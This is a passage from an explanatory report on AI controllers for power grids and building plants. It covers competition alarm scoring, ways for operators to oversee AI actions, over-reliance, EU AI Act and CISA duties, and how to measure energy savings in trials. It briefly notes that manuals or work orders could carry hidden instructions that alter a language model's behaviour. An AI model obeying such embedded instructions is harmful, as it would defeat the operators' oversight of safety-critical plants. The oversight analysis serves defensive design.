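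A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. A later one would leave no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes, and the published formula is

warning score = 100 × (1 − gap / 25) × area factor,

where the gap is the number of minutes by which the warning missed the ideal time. The area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. A week without a blackout scored 100, and a blackout without a valid warning scored −200. The warning score made up 30 percent of the total and the operating score 70 percent.

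For a warning 20 minutes ahead in the right area, the formula gives 100 × (1 − 15/25) = 40. The reported scores are higher and match a version that squares the fraction, which would give 64.

The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. The individual scores imply that only one of those nine warnings named the right area, so an operator who trusted the other eight would have looked in the wrong place first.

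The winner was better at judging when it needed help. It searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if no sequence cleared the overload. The runner-up based its alarms more on whether there was an overload, so it used up its budget faster. The runner-up had less than one unit left 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the winner.

Marot and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule could provide the warnings. The rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. A second version simulated the loss of vulnerable lines and added a warning if a loss would cause a serious overload.

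| Agent | Valid warnings, simple rule | Valid warnings, with simulated faults |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Expert program that corrects overloads | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The more capable agent's failures were harder to predict. It solved the easy problems itself, so an overload no longer meant a blackout was coming, and its remaining failures were complicated. As controllers improve, operators may therefore get fewer calls for help but find each one harder to deal with.

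No human operator took part in this competition, so nobody acted on the alarms, and a formula determined the attention budget. A warning that would have let a person prevent the blackout scored the same as a useless one sent at the same time. Unnecessary alarms carried no penalty unless they left the agent unable to send a later one.

### From simulators to control rooms

All the competition results come from simulators, as do those of Zetto and colleagues, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can safely switch lines on a live grid. In real control rooms, engineers dealing with congested lines have limited access to automated decision-support tools, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). They look for remedies by hand, using their experience to decide what to simulate.

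The EU-funded AI4REALNET project is trying to bring the competition methods closer to real operation. Its partners include the transmission operators RTE and TenneT, and it runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a supervision screen that shows operators each AI recommendation with its context and measures of its robustness. The project has used upgraded simulators to demonstrate its framework for power grids, railways and air traffic.

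In February 2026, the partners were still testing the code. They planned to combine the components that April on a virtual machine at RTE, according to a presentation published by LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation. Parts of the project will go into AINETUS, an open-source grid assistant described in Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. Installing software at a grid operator is a step towards live use, but it doesn't give the software control of the grid.

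### Four ways to divide the work

An AI can advise operators, act after they approve, act alone and raise alarms, or act alone and have its actions reviewed later. The right choice depends mostly on how much time the operator has and what they can check in that time.

| Arrangement | Time needed | Workload | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, which the operator carries out | Tens of minutes to hours | High | The proposal and several alternatives |
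| Approval of each action | A few minutes per action | Moderate on average, high in an emergency | The predicted effect of the action |
| Autonomy with alarms | Enough warning to understand the problem | Low, then suddenly high | The state of the grid, with little time to study how it got there |
| Autonomy with later review | None during operation | Moderate, at planned times | Complete records, but too late to prevent harm |

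Advice from an AI suits planning done hours ahead, when the operator has time to simulate the AI's plan, compare it with another and ask a colleague. Following advice becomes tiring when operators must carry out many small decisions by hand, which is why Google's data-centre operators asked for automatic control.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a process in which an operator reviews an AI's recommendations for congested lines. The operator sees each recommendation with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence, and can accept it, ask for more information or look for a different action.

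The winning agent in 2021 took about 24 actions a week, so an operator who spent ten minutes checking each one would need about four hours. That seems manageable on average, but the actions can come in quick succession. Suppose a line will disconnect after 15 minutes of overload and the AI needs four actions, five minutes apart, to relieve it. If the operator spends ten minutes checking the first, it is taken at minute 10 and the second at minute 15, just as the line disconnects.

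Operators can avoid this by approving a whole sequence at once or by approving responses in advance. During a quiet hour, for example, an operator might allow the AI to split a certain substation if a certain line trips, provided that a simulation run at that point shows every line within its limits. The largest competition grid has 186 lines, and spending two minutes on the loss of each would take over six hours, so it makes sense to start with the faults that would overload something.

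Autonomy with alarms works only if the alarm comes early enough for the operator to understand the situation. In the 2021 results, the best agent gave a valid warning before only five of its eight failures, which suggests that this is hard to achieve. The absence of an alarm from such an agent is weak evidence that the grid is safe. Later review is suitable for actions that are easy to reverse and can't cause a blackout before the review.

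The slower plants in earlier sections have different problems. A cooling controller makes 288 small decisions a day, so approving a range of setpoints is more practical for operators than approving each one. In a treatment works, the operator has hours to consider a change in aeration, but can judge it only as well as they can predict its slow effects on the microbes.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

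A person who approves every action may stop checking them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries, warns that staff can miss safety information if the AI misses it. Staff may also lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. These risks are plausible, but the guidance cites no experiments that measure them in control rooms. The grid competitions could not measure them either, because they had no human operators.

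Ordinary approval records are a poor way to detect over-reliance. Suppose an AI makes 24 recommendations a week and 99 percent are right, so a bad one appears about once a month. An operator who approves everything will have almost the same approval rate as one who checks every recommendation carefully.

A training simulator can directly test whether operators catch bad recommendations. Trainers could spread 20 recommendations known to be wrong among many normal ones and count how many each operator accepts. A control group would face the same situations without AI advice, because some of them would be difficult for anyone. Even 20 is a small sample, since an operator who misses 10 percent of bad recommendations has a 12 percent chance of catching all 20.

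To test whether operators are losing skill, trainers could switch the AI off and measure how long operators take to clear an overload. They would need baseline results from before the AI was installed, and would repeat the test every few months with new scenarios of similar difficulty. If the times get longer, regular shifts without the AI might restore the skill.

False alarms can also lead operators to ignore good warnings. CISA advises comparing an AI's false positives with how often real problems occur. Suppose two of the 2,016 steps in a week need attention. A detector that catches both but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others raises 22 alarms, only two of them real. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right 91 percent of the time but will miss both real problems.

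CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they can see and hear. In a grid control room, a second power-flow simulator would be a useful check if it used independent measurements.

### Language models between operator and controller

A large language model could make a controller easier to supervise by explaining its actions or turning an operator's instructions into constraints. Most of the evidence comes from buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and judged none ready for routine use, three suitable for near-term use and 63 still at the research stage.

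Fifteen of the studies were mainly about control, and 12 of those were done only in simulation. Two others describe the same trial in a real office, where a model used heat maps and occupants' comments to choose temperatures while people supervised. The reported energy savings were 47.9 percent over about seven and a half weeks. That is encouraging, but such a short trial in one office provides little evidence about other buildings or seasons.

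Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the models available in December 2026, so the error rates they report are probably out of date. The shortage of field trials is a more lasting problem, because a better model still has to work with a building's faulty sensors and incomplete records.

An explanation can be convincing without being the real reason for an action. In one study in the review, extra training raised a model's accuracy at diagnosing faults from 29.5 percent to nearly 100 percent, but the model could still give the wrong cause for a correct diagnosis. A convincing explanation may make a grid operator more likely to approve a bad switching action.

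Explanations are safer when they contain claims that other software can test. For example, a power-flow simulator can test the claim "Without this action, line 7 will reach 104 percent of its limit at 18:00", while "This action improves stability" is hard to check. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the controller acted for that reason, but it gives the operator a sound reason to approve the action.

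Translating instructions into constraints has a similar weakness. Suppose a storm is coming and an operator asks the AI to keep the eastern lines secure overnight. The language model might write:

flow on lines 3 and 4 ≤ 80% of their limits, from 18:00 to 06:00.

This constraint is valid, and the controller can obey it. But if line 3 trips while lines 3 and 4 are each carrying 80 percent of their limits, line 4 may have to carry far more than its limit. The operator probably meant that the grid should survive the loss of either line. Neubauer and colleagues found the same kind of error in building models that ran without faults but had the wrong geometry or schedules.

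The chiller managers in an earlier section could recognise a violation more easily than they could write a complete rule. Before applying a constraint, software could therefore show the operator one situation that the new rule allows, one that it forbids, and how the rule would have changed yesterday's operation. An operator who saw line 4 overload in the allowed example would notice the mistake. Asking the model to translate the instruction several times would also help, because different translations would reveal that the instruction was ambiguous.

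A system built on a language model can be cheap and fast enough for slow decisions. One that advised a model-predictive controller cost between 1.3 and 3.2 cents per request in a simulated week, and one for chillers took about two seconds per decision. Neubauer and colleagues recommend keeping the limits and a backup controller outside the language model, having people review anything related to safety, and recording the prompts, answers and overrides. They also warn that a manual or work order could contain hidden instructions that change what the model does.

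Helping people run studies is a lower-risk use of AI in power grids. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) connect language models to grid simulators so that trainees can explore scenarios without first learning every program. An error in this setting can still mislead a trainee, but it doesn't switch a real line.

### What the rules require

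The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. An AI that prevents overloads probably qualifies. A tool that only looks for cheaper redispatch might not, although the distinction is hard to draw if its choices also affect grid security.

The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under amendments now in force, they start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). DLA Piper lists critical infrastructure among the uses given the later date. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

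Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

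The Act does not require a person to approve every action in a power grid. An AI controller could advise the operator, wait for approval, or act on its own and raise alarms, and any of these could comply if the operator has enough information and time to intervene. Reviewing records the next day would probably not be enough by itself, because the Act requires oversight while the system is running.

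CISA's guidance is voluntary but more cautious about autonomy. It advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. It also recommends setting thresholds for returning to conventional control and logging the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from an operator's.

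Under both the Act and the guidance, people should be able to stop the AI, but stopping it partway through a sequence of switching actions can be dangerous. If the first action disconnects a line and the second would have moved power away from neighbouring lines, stopping between them could leave those lines overloaded. Before the AI gets any control, engineers should work out a safe way back from every intermediate step, and operators should practise it in a simulator with the AI switched off.

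## Checking savings and service once the controller is running

Operators who can switch an AI controller off need a way to judge whether to keep it on. The usual argument for keeping it is a saving, but meters can't measure this directly because a plant runs under one controller at a time while the weather and demand keep changing. To calculate the saving, operators need a baseline, which is an estimate of what the plant would have used under the old rules in the same conditions. The error in the baseline can easily be larger than the saving.

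Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, simulated 3,000 French homes through the weather of six real years, with no energy-saving measures added. When they used one year's average consumption to predict another year's, the average error was 5.9 percent. Accounting for outdoor temperature and sunshine cut the error to about 1.3 percent. If bills aren't adjusted for weather, a controller that saved 5 percent could therefore appear to have saved nothing.

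### Before and after, modelled, or alternating

A before-and-after comparison is the easiest to arrange. *A Field Evaluation of Cloud-Based Predictive HVAC Control Software* (Gilliland, 2016) describes one that an independent engineering firm carried out in a six-floor office building in San Diego. The firm metered the heating and cooling equipment for 18 months before the software took over and 10 months afterwards. After adjusting for weather, it found a saving of 10.7 percent. The fifth floor had emptied at the end of 2013, partway through the "before" period. When the building's staff mentioned this, the firm excluded the 2013 data, which would otherwise have made the drop in energy use from the empty floor look like a saving from the software.

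The weather adjustment comes from a modelled baseline. Engineers fit a formula to days under the old control, then apply it to the days under the AI:

saving = sum over the AI's days of (predicted use under the old control − measured use).

The formula can be simple. Suppose that without the AI, a hotel uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours a day, plus 150 for every degree by which the day's average temperature exceeds 20 °C. At 30 °C, the prediction is 3,500. If the hotel used 3,200 that day under the AI, it saved 300 kilowatt-hours.

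This kind of baseline can become inaccurate when the building changes. Ali and colleagues built one for the second of their two hotels. It predicted the total for one 46-day period under the old control to within 0.07 percent. Over a different 43-day period it was off by 7.9 percent, because the hotel was using 26 percent more energy than a year earlier for the same outdoor heat and humidity. An error of that size could hide most of a 10 percent saving or make it look nearly twice as large.

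This seems to be common. Gondian and Thiery cite a 2019 test by Touzani and colleagues on 537 real commercial buildings, in which the best method's 95 percent intervals contained the true energy use only 71 percent of the time. In the simulated French homes, the better methods came close to 95 percent. One explanation is that real buildings change in ways that simulated homes don't, and no weather formula can correct for those changes.

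Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024), in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, cite a survey of home trials in which savings were consistently higher when measured against a modelled baseline than against an old controller that actually ran. They also quote a developer who told them that savings depend mainly on "how bad the original control was". They recommend fixing stuck dampers and clogged filters before the comparison starts, so that the AI isn't credited with savings a technician could have achieved.

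Alternating between the two controllers, as the chiller trials did, accounts for most slow changes, because an empty floor or a new tenant affects both. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested a version that picks each day's controller at random. It used two years of hourly data from 639 commercial buildings and added the calculated effect of a change in chilled-water temperature. The random method typically needed 36 weeks, compared with 104 for a before-and-after comparison, and came much closer to the true saving when occupancy changed. Because the effect was calculated, the test left out the main difficulty with alternating in practice, which is that heat carries over from one day to the next.

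### Heat left behind at the handover

Suppose a house uses 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day with its old thermostat and 45 with an AI controller, a true saving of 10 percent. The controller saves partly by keeping the house 1 °C cooler. The house stores 6.5 kilowatt-hours of heat per degree, and its heat pump delivers 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, so reheating the house by one degree takes 2.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

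If the two controllers swap every midnight, the AI always starts with a warm house and can let it cool before heating, which leaves the old thermostat with a cool house to warm up each time.

| | Settled use | Use when alternating daily |
|---|---|---|
| Old thermostat | 50.0 kWh | 52.6 kWh |
| AI | 45.0 kWh | 42.4 kWh |
| Apparent saving | 10% | 19% |

The AI controller leaves part of its heating to the controller it is being compared with, which almost doubles its apparent saving. A controller that stores heat before midnight looks worse than it is, because the other controller benefits from the stored heat.

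The standard remedy is to discard the data from the first few hours after each handover. In this house, that would probably be long enough for the air and furniture to adjust, but thick walls and floors respond more slowly. If their time constant is nine hours, they take more than a day to settle, so switching every day would leave no data to analyse.

Longer turns solve the carry-over problem but give fewer comparisons. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out that precision depends on the total number of assignments. Twelve weeks allow 84 daily turns but only 12 weekly ones. The paper also proposes a series of experiments to find out how long the carry-over lasts.

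*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes a compromise for schedules set by chance. The analyst groups neighbouring turns into sections before looking at the schedule, then keeps only the sections that had the same controller throughout and drops the start of each. If a coin toss picks the controller each day for 84 days, there are 42 two-day sections, and about half of them will have the same controller on both days. Dropping the first day of each of those leaves about 21 usable days.

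The same paper tests whether a future assignment affects present results, which can also happen in a plant. If a model-predictive controller's planning window ends at the midnight handover, its plan gains nothing from leaving heat in storage. The window should therefore extend past midnight, as if the controller were going to keep running the plant.

None of this helps at a treatment works, because its microbes adapt too slowly for alternation to work. The staggered starts and parallel basins described earlier suit it better.

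### How long a trial has to last

ASHRAE's Guideline 14, a standard for measuring energy savings, has a formula for the uncertainty of a saving. Ali and colleagues turn it round to plan their live trial:

U = t × 1.26 × CV × √[(n/n′) × (1 + 2/n) / m] / F

- U is the uncertainty as a share of the saving, so 0.5 means "to within half its size".
- t sets the confidence level and is about 1 for 68 percent.
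- CV is the baseline's typical daily error, here 8.6 percent of average use.
- n is the number of days used to fit the baseline, here 365.
- n′ is the number of independent days that those are worth.
- m is the number of days under the AI, and F is the saving as a fraction.

The baseline's errors run in streaks, because a busy week pushes up seven days in a row. The correlation between one day's error and the next, ρ, is 0.70 here. As Gondian and Thiery explain, the ratio is then

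n/n′ = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) = 1.70 / 0.30 = 5.67,

so a year of data is worth only about 64 independent days. Putting in the numbers gives

U = 1.26 × 0.086 × √(5.67 × 1.005) / (F√m) = 0.259 / (F√m).

For a 10 percent saving and U = 0.5, √m is 0.259 / 0.05 = 5.2, so the trial needs 27 days. For a 5 percent saving, √m doubles and the trial needs 107 days, which Ali and colleagues round to four months. Raising the confidence to 95 percent makes both trials nearly four times as long.

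| True saving | Days needed at 68% confidence | Days needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 103 |
| 5% | 107 | 411 |

Four weeks of measurement would give an estimated saving of 10 percent, give or take 5 percentage points, with about a one-in-six chance that the true saving is below 5 percent. That is enough to be fairly sure the controller saves something, but it is a poor basis for a contract that pays for each kilowatt-hour saved.

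Guideline 14 usually requires the uncertainty to be less than half the saving, and the result meets that standard, which Gilliland also applied in San Diego. The uncertainty there was 4.4 percent at 68 percent confidence. If that means percentage points of energy use, the true saving was probably between 6 and 15 percent, and the 95 percent interval would be about 2 to 19 percent.

The formula accounts for random scatter around the baseline but not for drift in the baseline itself, so a longer trial would not remove the 7.9 percent error at the hotel. Gondian and Thiery also found that the formula becomes less accurate as the correlation rises. Their weather-adjusted models had average correlations of around 0.3 or less, so 0.70 is well into the range where they would distrust the formula. It is safest to treat 27 days as a minimum.

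Improving the baseline shortens the trial needed and is easier than waiting for more data. When Ali and colleagues refitted their baseline on 607 days of data from the old control, its daily error fell from 8.6 to 6.5 percent. If the correlation stayed the same, the four-week trial would shrink to about 15 days. At either length, a trial in one month provides no evidence about the saving in another season.

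### Two controllers in an Indiana house

The trials by Mulayim and colleagues, mentioned earlier, show what a month of data can establish. The researchers had MPC and RL controllers each set the thermostat of an occupied 1920s house heated by a heat pump with electric backup. They kept only days on which one controller ran for at least 20 hours, which left 65 days of ordinary thermostat control, 23 of MPC and 23 of RL.

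The study fitted a straight line to daily energy use against outdoor temperature for each controller and compared the slopes. Model predictive control (MPC) saved 18.1 percent (95 percent interval 4.4 to 30.9), and reinforcement learning (RL) saved 20.9 percent (2.6 to 38.3).

Both controllers also kept the house cooler, with an average indoor temperature of 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under RL, compared with 19.9 °C under the ordinary thermostat. A cooler house needs less heating, so Mulayim and colleagues repeated the analysis using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. This removes the saving from keeping the house cooler and leaves the saving from running the equipment better, for example by using less backup heat. The saving fell to 11.3 percent for MPC (7.3 to 15.2) and 8.0 percent for RL (4.1 to 11.9).

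The fitted lines let us split the saving on a typical day at 0 °C, assuming the house is at its average temperature under each controller.

| | Electricity used | Total saving | From a cooler house | From better operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 51.6 kWh | – | – | – |
| MPC | 42.2 kWh | 9.4 kWh | 3.6 kWh | 5.8 kWh |
| RL | 40.0 kWh | 11.6 kWh | 7.5 kWh | 4.1 kWh |

Nearly two-thirds of RL's saving came from the lower temperature. It may be fair to count part of that, because the ordinary thermostat kept the house warmer than its occupants had asked for. Their schedule was 18 °C from midnight to 6:00 and 20 °C otherwise, an average of 19.5 °C. By the same fitted line, lowering the average from 19.9 to 19.5 °C would save about 4 percent without AI.

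**How the RL reward was set.** Both controllers had an objective of the same form, in dollars:

cost = 0.80 × peak kilowatts + 0.15 × kilowatt-hours + w × degree-hours away from the schedule.

The model predictive controller recalculated the discomfort price, w, every 12 hours. It tested several values in simulation and took the lowest one that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10 percent, then multiplied it by 1.1 for the day and 0.2 for the night. The reinforcement learning controller could not do this, so Mulayim and colleagues fixed its w at $3, a value they had tuned by hand in simulation.

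They attribute the cool house in very cold weather to this weight, but $3 seems too high to explain it. By their fit, keeping the house one degree warmer for an hour takes about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 3 cents. A controller that directly minimised the cost with this weight included would almost certainly have kept to the schedule whenever the heat pump had enough capacity.

Instead of minimising it directly, the RL controller planned with a simpler internal cost. It first learned the weights in this cost by imitating the old control, then adjusted them to improve the reward, usually once a day. The $3 therefore affected the heating only through these adjustments. The weight on temperature started near zero, jumped on the first day and was still rising when the trial ended. The thermostat also had its own sensor in a different place, and it often stopped the heating before the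 house reached the temperature the controller had planned.

The first of the three discomfort reports under RL came on the second day, when the house got cold. The other two came in mid-February, when the indoor temperature was at the scheduled 18 °C. The discomfort term would have been zero at those moments, even though an occupant was cold enough to report it.

Both controllers probably saved energy, since neither interval includes zero. The amount is uncertain, particularly for RL, whose interval runs from 3 to 38 percent. The trial doesn't show which controller saved more. RL's estimated savings were 2.8 percentage points higher than MPC's, but the interval for the difference runs from 25 points higher to 20 points lower. After adjustment for indoor temperature, MPC's estimated savings were slightly higher, but that interval also includes zero.

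These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they come from a standard regression that treats each day as independent. If the errors on consecutive days had a correlation of 0.5, 23 days would give about as much information as eight independent days. RL also ran in early 2025, two winters after the thermostat data were collected, so any change in the house or its occupants' habits could affect its result. The evidence for MPC is stronger because its days fell in the same winter as the baseline's.

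### Controllers that were dropped

Good trial results have not kept controllers in service. Henze and colleagues report that Siemens stopped working on MPC for commercial buildings around 2016, and that Johnson Controls dissolved its MPC team around 2019. These were business decisions and don't show that the controllers had stopped saving energy. An earlier Siemens-backed trial found that the savings from MPC would probably not repay the cost of installing it.

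A controller can produce real savings and still not recover its cost. In San Diego, the savings would have taken 6.5 years to cover the cost of the software without a subsidy, but the usual contract lasted five years. For the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time could cost as much as several years of savings.

At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, model predictive control cut the energy use of an office building's rooftop units by about 40 percent over 31 days of mild autumn weather. The laboratory's engineers then wrote a simple schedule that imitates the controller by adjusting the supply air according to the outdoor temperature. According to Henze and colleagues, the schedule keeps much of the saving with far less complexity. Replacing a controller with a simple rule copied from its behaviour may be the best way to retire it,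 and this example suggests comparing any AI controller with such a rule before paying for another year.

Savings from control are also easier to lose than savings from insulation. Henze and colleagues write that these savings can disappear when a network connection fails or a frustrated operator switches the controller off, and that a few complaints from occupants can end a project. They call for more case studies of savings that last. Few studies seem to follow a controller for years, so how quickly savings typically fade is unknown.

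### What to keep checking

A monthly report should show the quality of service alongside the savings, and service should be measured with data the controller doesn't use. In San Diego, the engineers placed their own temperature and humidity sensors on each floor and asked the facilities director to track complaints about heat and cold. Neither the sensor readings nor the complaints showed a clear change, which makes the 10.7 percent saving more convincing. Complaint records should begin before the AI is installed, because three complaints in a month mean little without knowing the usual number. Each record should include the time and room so that someone can look up what the controller was doing.

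The reported saving should cover every hour since installation, including those when the AI was off. The RL trial in Indiana lost about seven days to five interruptions caused by failures in outside software or sensors, and its published saving of 20.9 percent excludes those days. If the ordinary thermostat was in control on those days, the saving over all 32 days would be nearer 16 percent. The reported saving should also include the hours when operators overrode the AI, with the reason for each override recorded, because operators tend to step in when something is going wrong.

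A failed connection can also corrupt the data a controller learns from. If the software records a command as carried out when the thermostat never received it, the controller learns from a setpoint change that didn't happen. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data.

The savings chart should show the date of every sensor calibration. If the saving drops the day after a technician corrects a temperature sensor, part of the earlier saving was a measurement error. The energy meter also needs checking, and it has to cover the whole building because of the error Khabbazi and Kircher found in trials of a few rooms.

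Energy bills rarely reflect wear on equipment. Starts, running hours and valve movements are usually in the logs, so engineers can compare them between days run by the AI and days run by the old controller. University of Michigan researchers ran experiments that shifted buildings' electricity use within the hour to help the grid, and concluded that some owners might need extra payment for the added energy use and wear.

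Once the AI runs every day, the baseline gradually becomes outdated because there are no new days under the old rules to refit it on. The remedy is to keep switching back to the old rules on randomly chosen days. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification* considers doing this after the main trial has ended, with a different share of days for each controller.

Running the old rules one day in ten would be reasonable for a building. If the AI saves 10 percent, this gives up savings equal to 1 percent of the building's energy use. Days about ten apart are nearly independent even when neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.70, because 0.70 to the tenth power is only 0.03. With a daily error of 8.6 percent, 36 such days a year would give the old rules' average use to within about 1.4 percent at 68 percent confidence. The AI's days add some uncertainty, but a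 drop in savings from 10 percent to nothing would still be obvious. Running the old rules regularly also shows whether they still work, which matters if the plant relies on them as a backup.

### When to reopen the objective

Some of these checks will find faults that an engineer can fix by repairing a sensor or refitting a model. Others will show that the objective no longer describes what people want, and then someone with authority over the plant has to decide again what the controller should aim for.

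A new tariff is the clearest reason to revise the objective, since a comfort penalty that was high enough at the old electricity price may be too low at the new one. If the tariff adds a demand charge, the objective also needs a term for the month's peak. New equipment can change which energy use the objective should count. After a site replaces a gas boiler with a heat pump, an objective that counts only electricity would treat all the heating as a new cost and miss the savings on gas.

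Changes in occupancy affect whose comfort counts. When a floor empties, the controller should stop cooling it, and when a clinic moves in, a temperature range chosen for offices may be wrong. The Indiana complaints at 18 °C need the same kind of review. Raising w would not have resolved them, because the house was already following its temperature schedule, so someone had to ask the occupants whether they still wanted 18 °C.

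A change of season can invalidate both the model and the objective. Mulayim's team later reused the MPC software for cooling in the same house without retuning it. Installation took only two days, but the model wasn't accurate enough to match the earlier savings. The objective also needs review, because humidity matters more in summer and a minimum room temperature doesn't protect occupants from heat.

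Slow harms that no term in the reward measures are the hardest to notice. A cooler house might grow mould behind the wardrobes by spring. A treatment works might lose its slower-growing microbes, or a filter might clog a little faster each month. The controller's score would stay high, so people have to inspect for such harms directly, and often enough to catch the damage while it is still reversible. They also need an inspection from before the AI started, or they won't know which damage is new. If they find harm, changing the existing weights won't address it, because no term measures it. The objective needs a new limit, such as a maximum humidity at the coldest wall, and the old rules should run the system until that limit is added.
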